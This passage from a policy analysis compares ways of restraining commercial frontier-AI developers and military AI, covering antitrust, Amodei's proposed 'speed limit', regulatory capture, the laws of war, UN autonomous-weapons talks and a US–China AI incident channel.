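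In September 2026 a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on frontier developers to set up such an agreement, negotiated jointly and open to third-party checks. Sacks rejects any special treatment for such an agreement. Constantin quotes him telling companies not to pretend that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Sacks argues that the companies are the frontier and can simply agree not to build superintelligence.

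Sacks is right that antitrust law doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, but the companies want to act together. Congress could create a narrow exemption, which Felstead suggests modelling on existing laws about joint research and information sharing. Alternatively, Congress could impose the same delay on every developer. This would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other.

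### Amodei's speed limit

In his November essay, Amodei proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government powers over the pace of frontier AI development. VandeHei and Allen report that the government could block training or releases. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first.

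Under the speed limit, the newest idea, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a frontier model before using it to help build the next one. Suppose, in an invented example, that a company takes 180 days to develop each model, its old model makes its researchers 1.5 times as productive, and its new one makes them twice as productive. Without the limit, it would get 360 days' worth of work done. A 60-day wait would reduce that by 30 days, or about 8%. If AI became much better at research, so that the old model doubled productivity and the new one multiplied it by ten, the same wait would reduce the work done by 27%. The limit would therefore slow companies only slightly now, but more as the danger grew.

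Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which in those two cases would cost it about 2% and 6%. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors and the race. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and used part of that time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company can evidently slow down by itself to some extent, but it has done less than its chief executive wants the law to require of everyone.

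OpenAI's leaders want limits too. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on the same day that developers should have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold of capability. Companies seldom ask for rules like these, and an industry that does should be easier to regulate than one that fights them. But Washington's response was cool. Sacks told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

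### Would the leading companies write the rules for themselves?

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He points out that the measures are mostly fixed costs, which a big developer with one family of models can absorb. They would be much less suitable for the many small, customised models that businesses use. If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 40% for one that takes in $50 million.

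Some evidence supports his suspicion. OpenAI published proposals for federal rules in 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposals explain how to override state laws in far more detail than how to measure danger or who should assess it. Karpf notes that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow, and in September it was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

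One reply is that a law can exempt small companies. SB 53, for example, reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But such an exemption would worsen a problem that VandeHei and Allen raise, which is that small models can also be dangerous, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A threshold based on what a model can do would address both problems better than one based on company size, but it requires tests that people can trust.

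Some details also fit the accusation poorly. A company that wanted protection from competitors and victims would want federal law to replace state laws and limit lawsuits, but Amodei opposes broad limits on state laws and any weakening of liability. The speed limit would also restrict companies with the best models the most, though a leading company loses less when everyone must obey a limit than when it waits alone.

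The objection is a good reason not to let the companies choose the thresholds or the auditors, but a weaker reason to have no rules, because without rules the companies decide everything themselves.

### The laws that apply to armies

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it still covers a general-purpose model that is sold to the public and also used by an army. European regulators could make the developer fix a flaw in a model used in a targeting system, but they could not regulate the targeting itself.

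The laws of war require every army to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive, and take feasible precautions. These rules apply whether the target came from an analyst or from Maven. But nobody inspects an army's targeting beforehand, and the state whose forces are accused is mostly responsible for enforcement. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike on the school in Minab was a war crime, yet no prosecution appears to have followed.

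Civil courts offer little redress to victims of military action. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the US government and the companies that had built the ship's air-defence system, which they said was badly designed. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected both claims because the deaths arose from combat, so the families could not bring the weapons makers before a jury, as Garcia could with Character.AI. In 1996 the United States settled with Iran, agreeing to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. The 1992 ruling is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes to sue the makers of military decision-support systems.

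The US military has its own rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it last revised in January 2023. Senior officials must review most weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves, before development and again before use. But the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. The review would not normally apply to Maven, because a human selects each target.

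Congress could make such rules harder to change. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress asks it to add protections for safety, ethics and legal obligations to the 2027 defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so a rule included in one is more likely to pass than a separate bill. The rule would still apply only to the United States, and much of the evidence that the Pentagon was following it would be secret.

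### Bans on weapons, and the UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but the talks have not yet produced binding rules. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning weapons that work without human control. The group of experts that runs the talks was due to report to a conference in November 2026, but any new protocol adopted there would take effect only six months after 20 countries had accepted it. The talks work by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. In November 2025, the United States and Russia were among five countries that voted against a UN resolution supporting the talks, while 156 voted for it.

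States have sometimes accepted stronger restraints than any AI company faces. In 1995, they agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before armies had deployed them widely. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit military sites, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, but the convention shows that armies can give up a weapon and let foreigners check that they have.

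AI is harder to inspect than chemical weapons. A drone that needs a human's permission to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army could remove that requirement with a software update after the inspectors had left. Without inspections, a state can break a ban in secret, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. Chemical weapons had also become less useful against well-equipped armies by the time they were banned, whereas AI is becoming more useful.

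An agreement between states might be easier to verify if it limited the training of frontier models rather than their military use, because training the largest models requires huge data centres and many specialised chips.

### A hotline and a compact

During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Before the summit, economic officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

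The published wording doesn't make clear whether an "incident" could be a military one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, so they may handle military accidents separately. Either channel could help after an AI-related clash at sea, but only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

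A hotline is also of little use to officials who don't know they are wrong. The American forces preparing to board the Chinese ship believed the false report, so they had no reason to call Beijing until someone began to doubt it.

Even so, the agreement is encouraging. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the *New York Times* in August that the United States couldn't get China to engage on nuclear arms control or missile defence, but that China seemed more interested in talking about AI.

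Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called on 30 November for countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but it cannot enforce what its members agree. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If so, Britain could delay a binding law while it seeks a non-binding agreement.

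| Restraint on militaries or states | Does it bind anyone? | Can outsiders check? | Does it cover military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | Yes, all armies | Mostly only after an attack | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, the US military, until the Pentagon changes it | Hardly | Yes, but not most decision-support systems |
| Proposals for the 2027 US defence bill | Only if Congress passes them | Partly, through Congress | Yes |
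| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Not yet | No inspection system exists | Yes, weapons |
| US–China incident channel | No known legal duty to report anything | No | Unclear |
| Manchester Compact | No, it is only a proposal | Possibly, through independent checks | Not specifically |

### Does easier to restrain mean less dangerous?

AI companies already face several binding laws that outsiders can at least partly enforce. The binding rules for militaries either leave enforcement to their own governments or are easy for those governments to change. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey also expected mitigations to reduce the danger from competition slightly more than the danger from weapons.

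But power over the companies does no good unless governments use it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the Trump administration believed that a hands-off policy towards commercial AI would help it win a race with China. Its approach has since become more cautious.

Suppose the commercial race has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and military AI has a 6% chance, and good rules would halve either figure. If governments have a 60% chance of adopting good rules for companies but only a 10% chance of adopting them for armies, the risks fall to 7% and 5.7%. The commercial race is still the greater risk, but the gap has shrunk from 4 percentage points to 1.3. A comparison that ignores likely future rules will therefore exaggerate the risk that is easier to control.

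The case for working on the commercial race may be strong all the same. If a campaign could raise the chance of good rules by five percentage points for companies and by one for armies, it would remove 0.25 points of risk in the first case and 0.03 in the second. But if so many people were already working on rules for companies that another campaign added only half a point there, it would remove 0.025 points, and the military would become the slightly better target. (All these figures are invented.)

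Rules for companies can also make the models that armies use safer, without requiring armies to agree to the rules or inspectors to enter secret bases.

Some of the most useful restraints on armies don't need a treaty either. The US government could restore the nine lost jobs on Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm, and require a label on every intelligence report written with the help of AI, without waiting for China or the United Nations. Both measures would cost very little by military standards.
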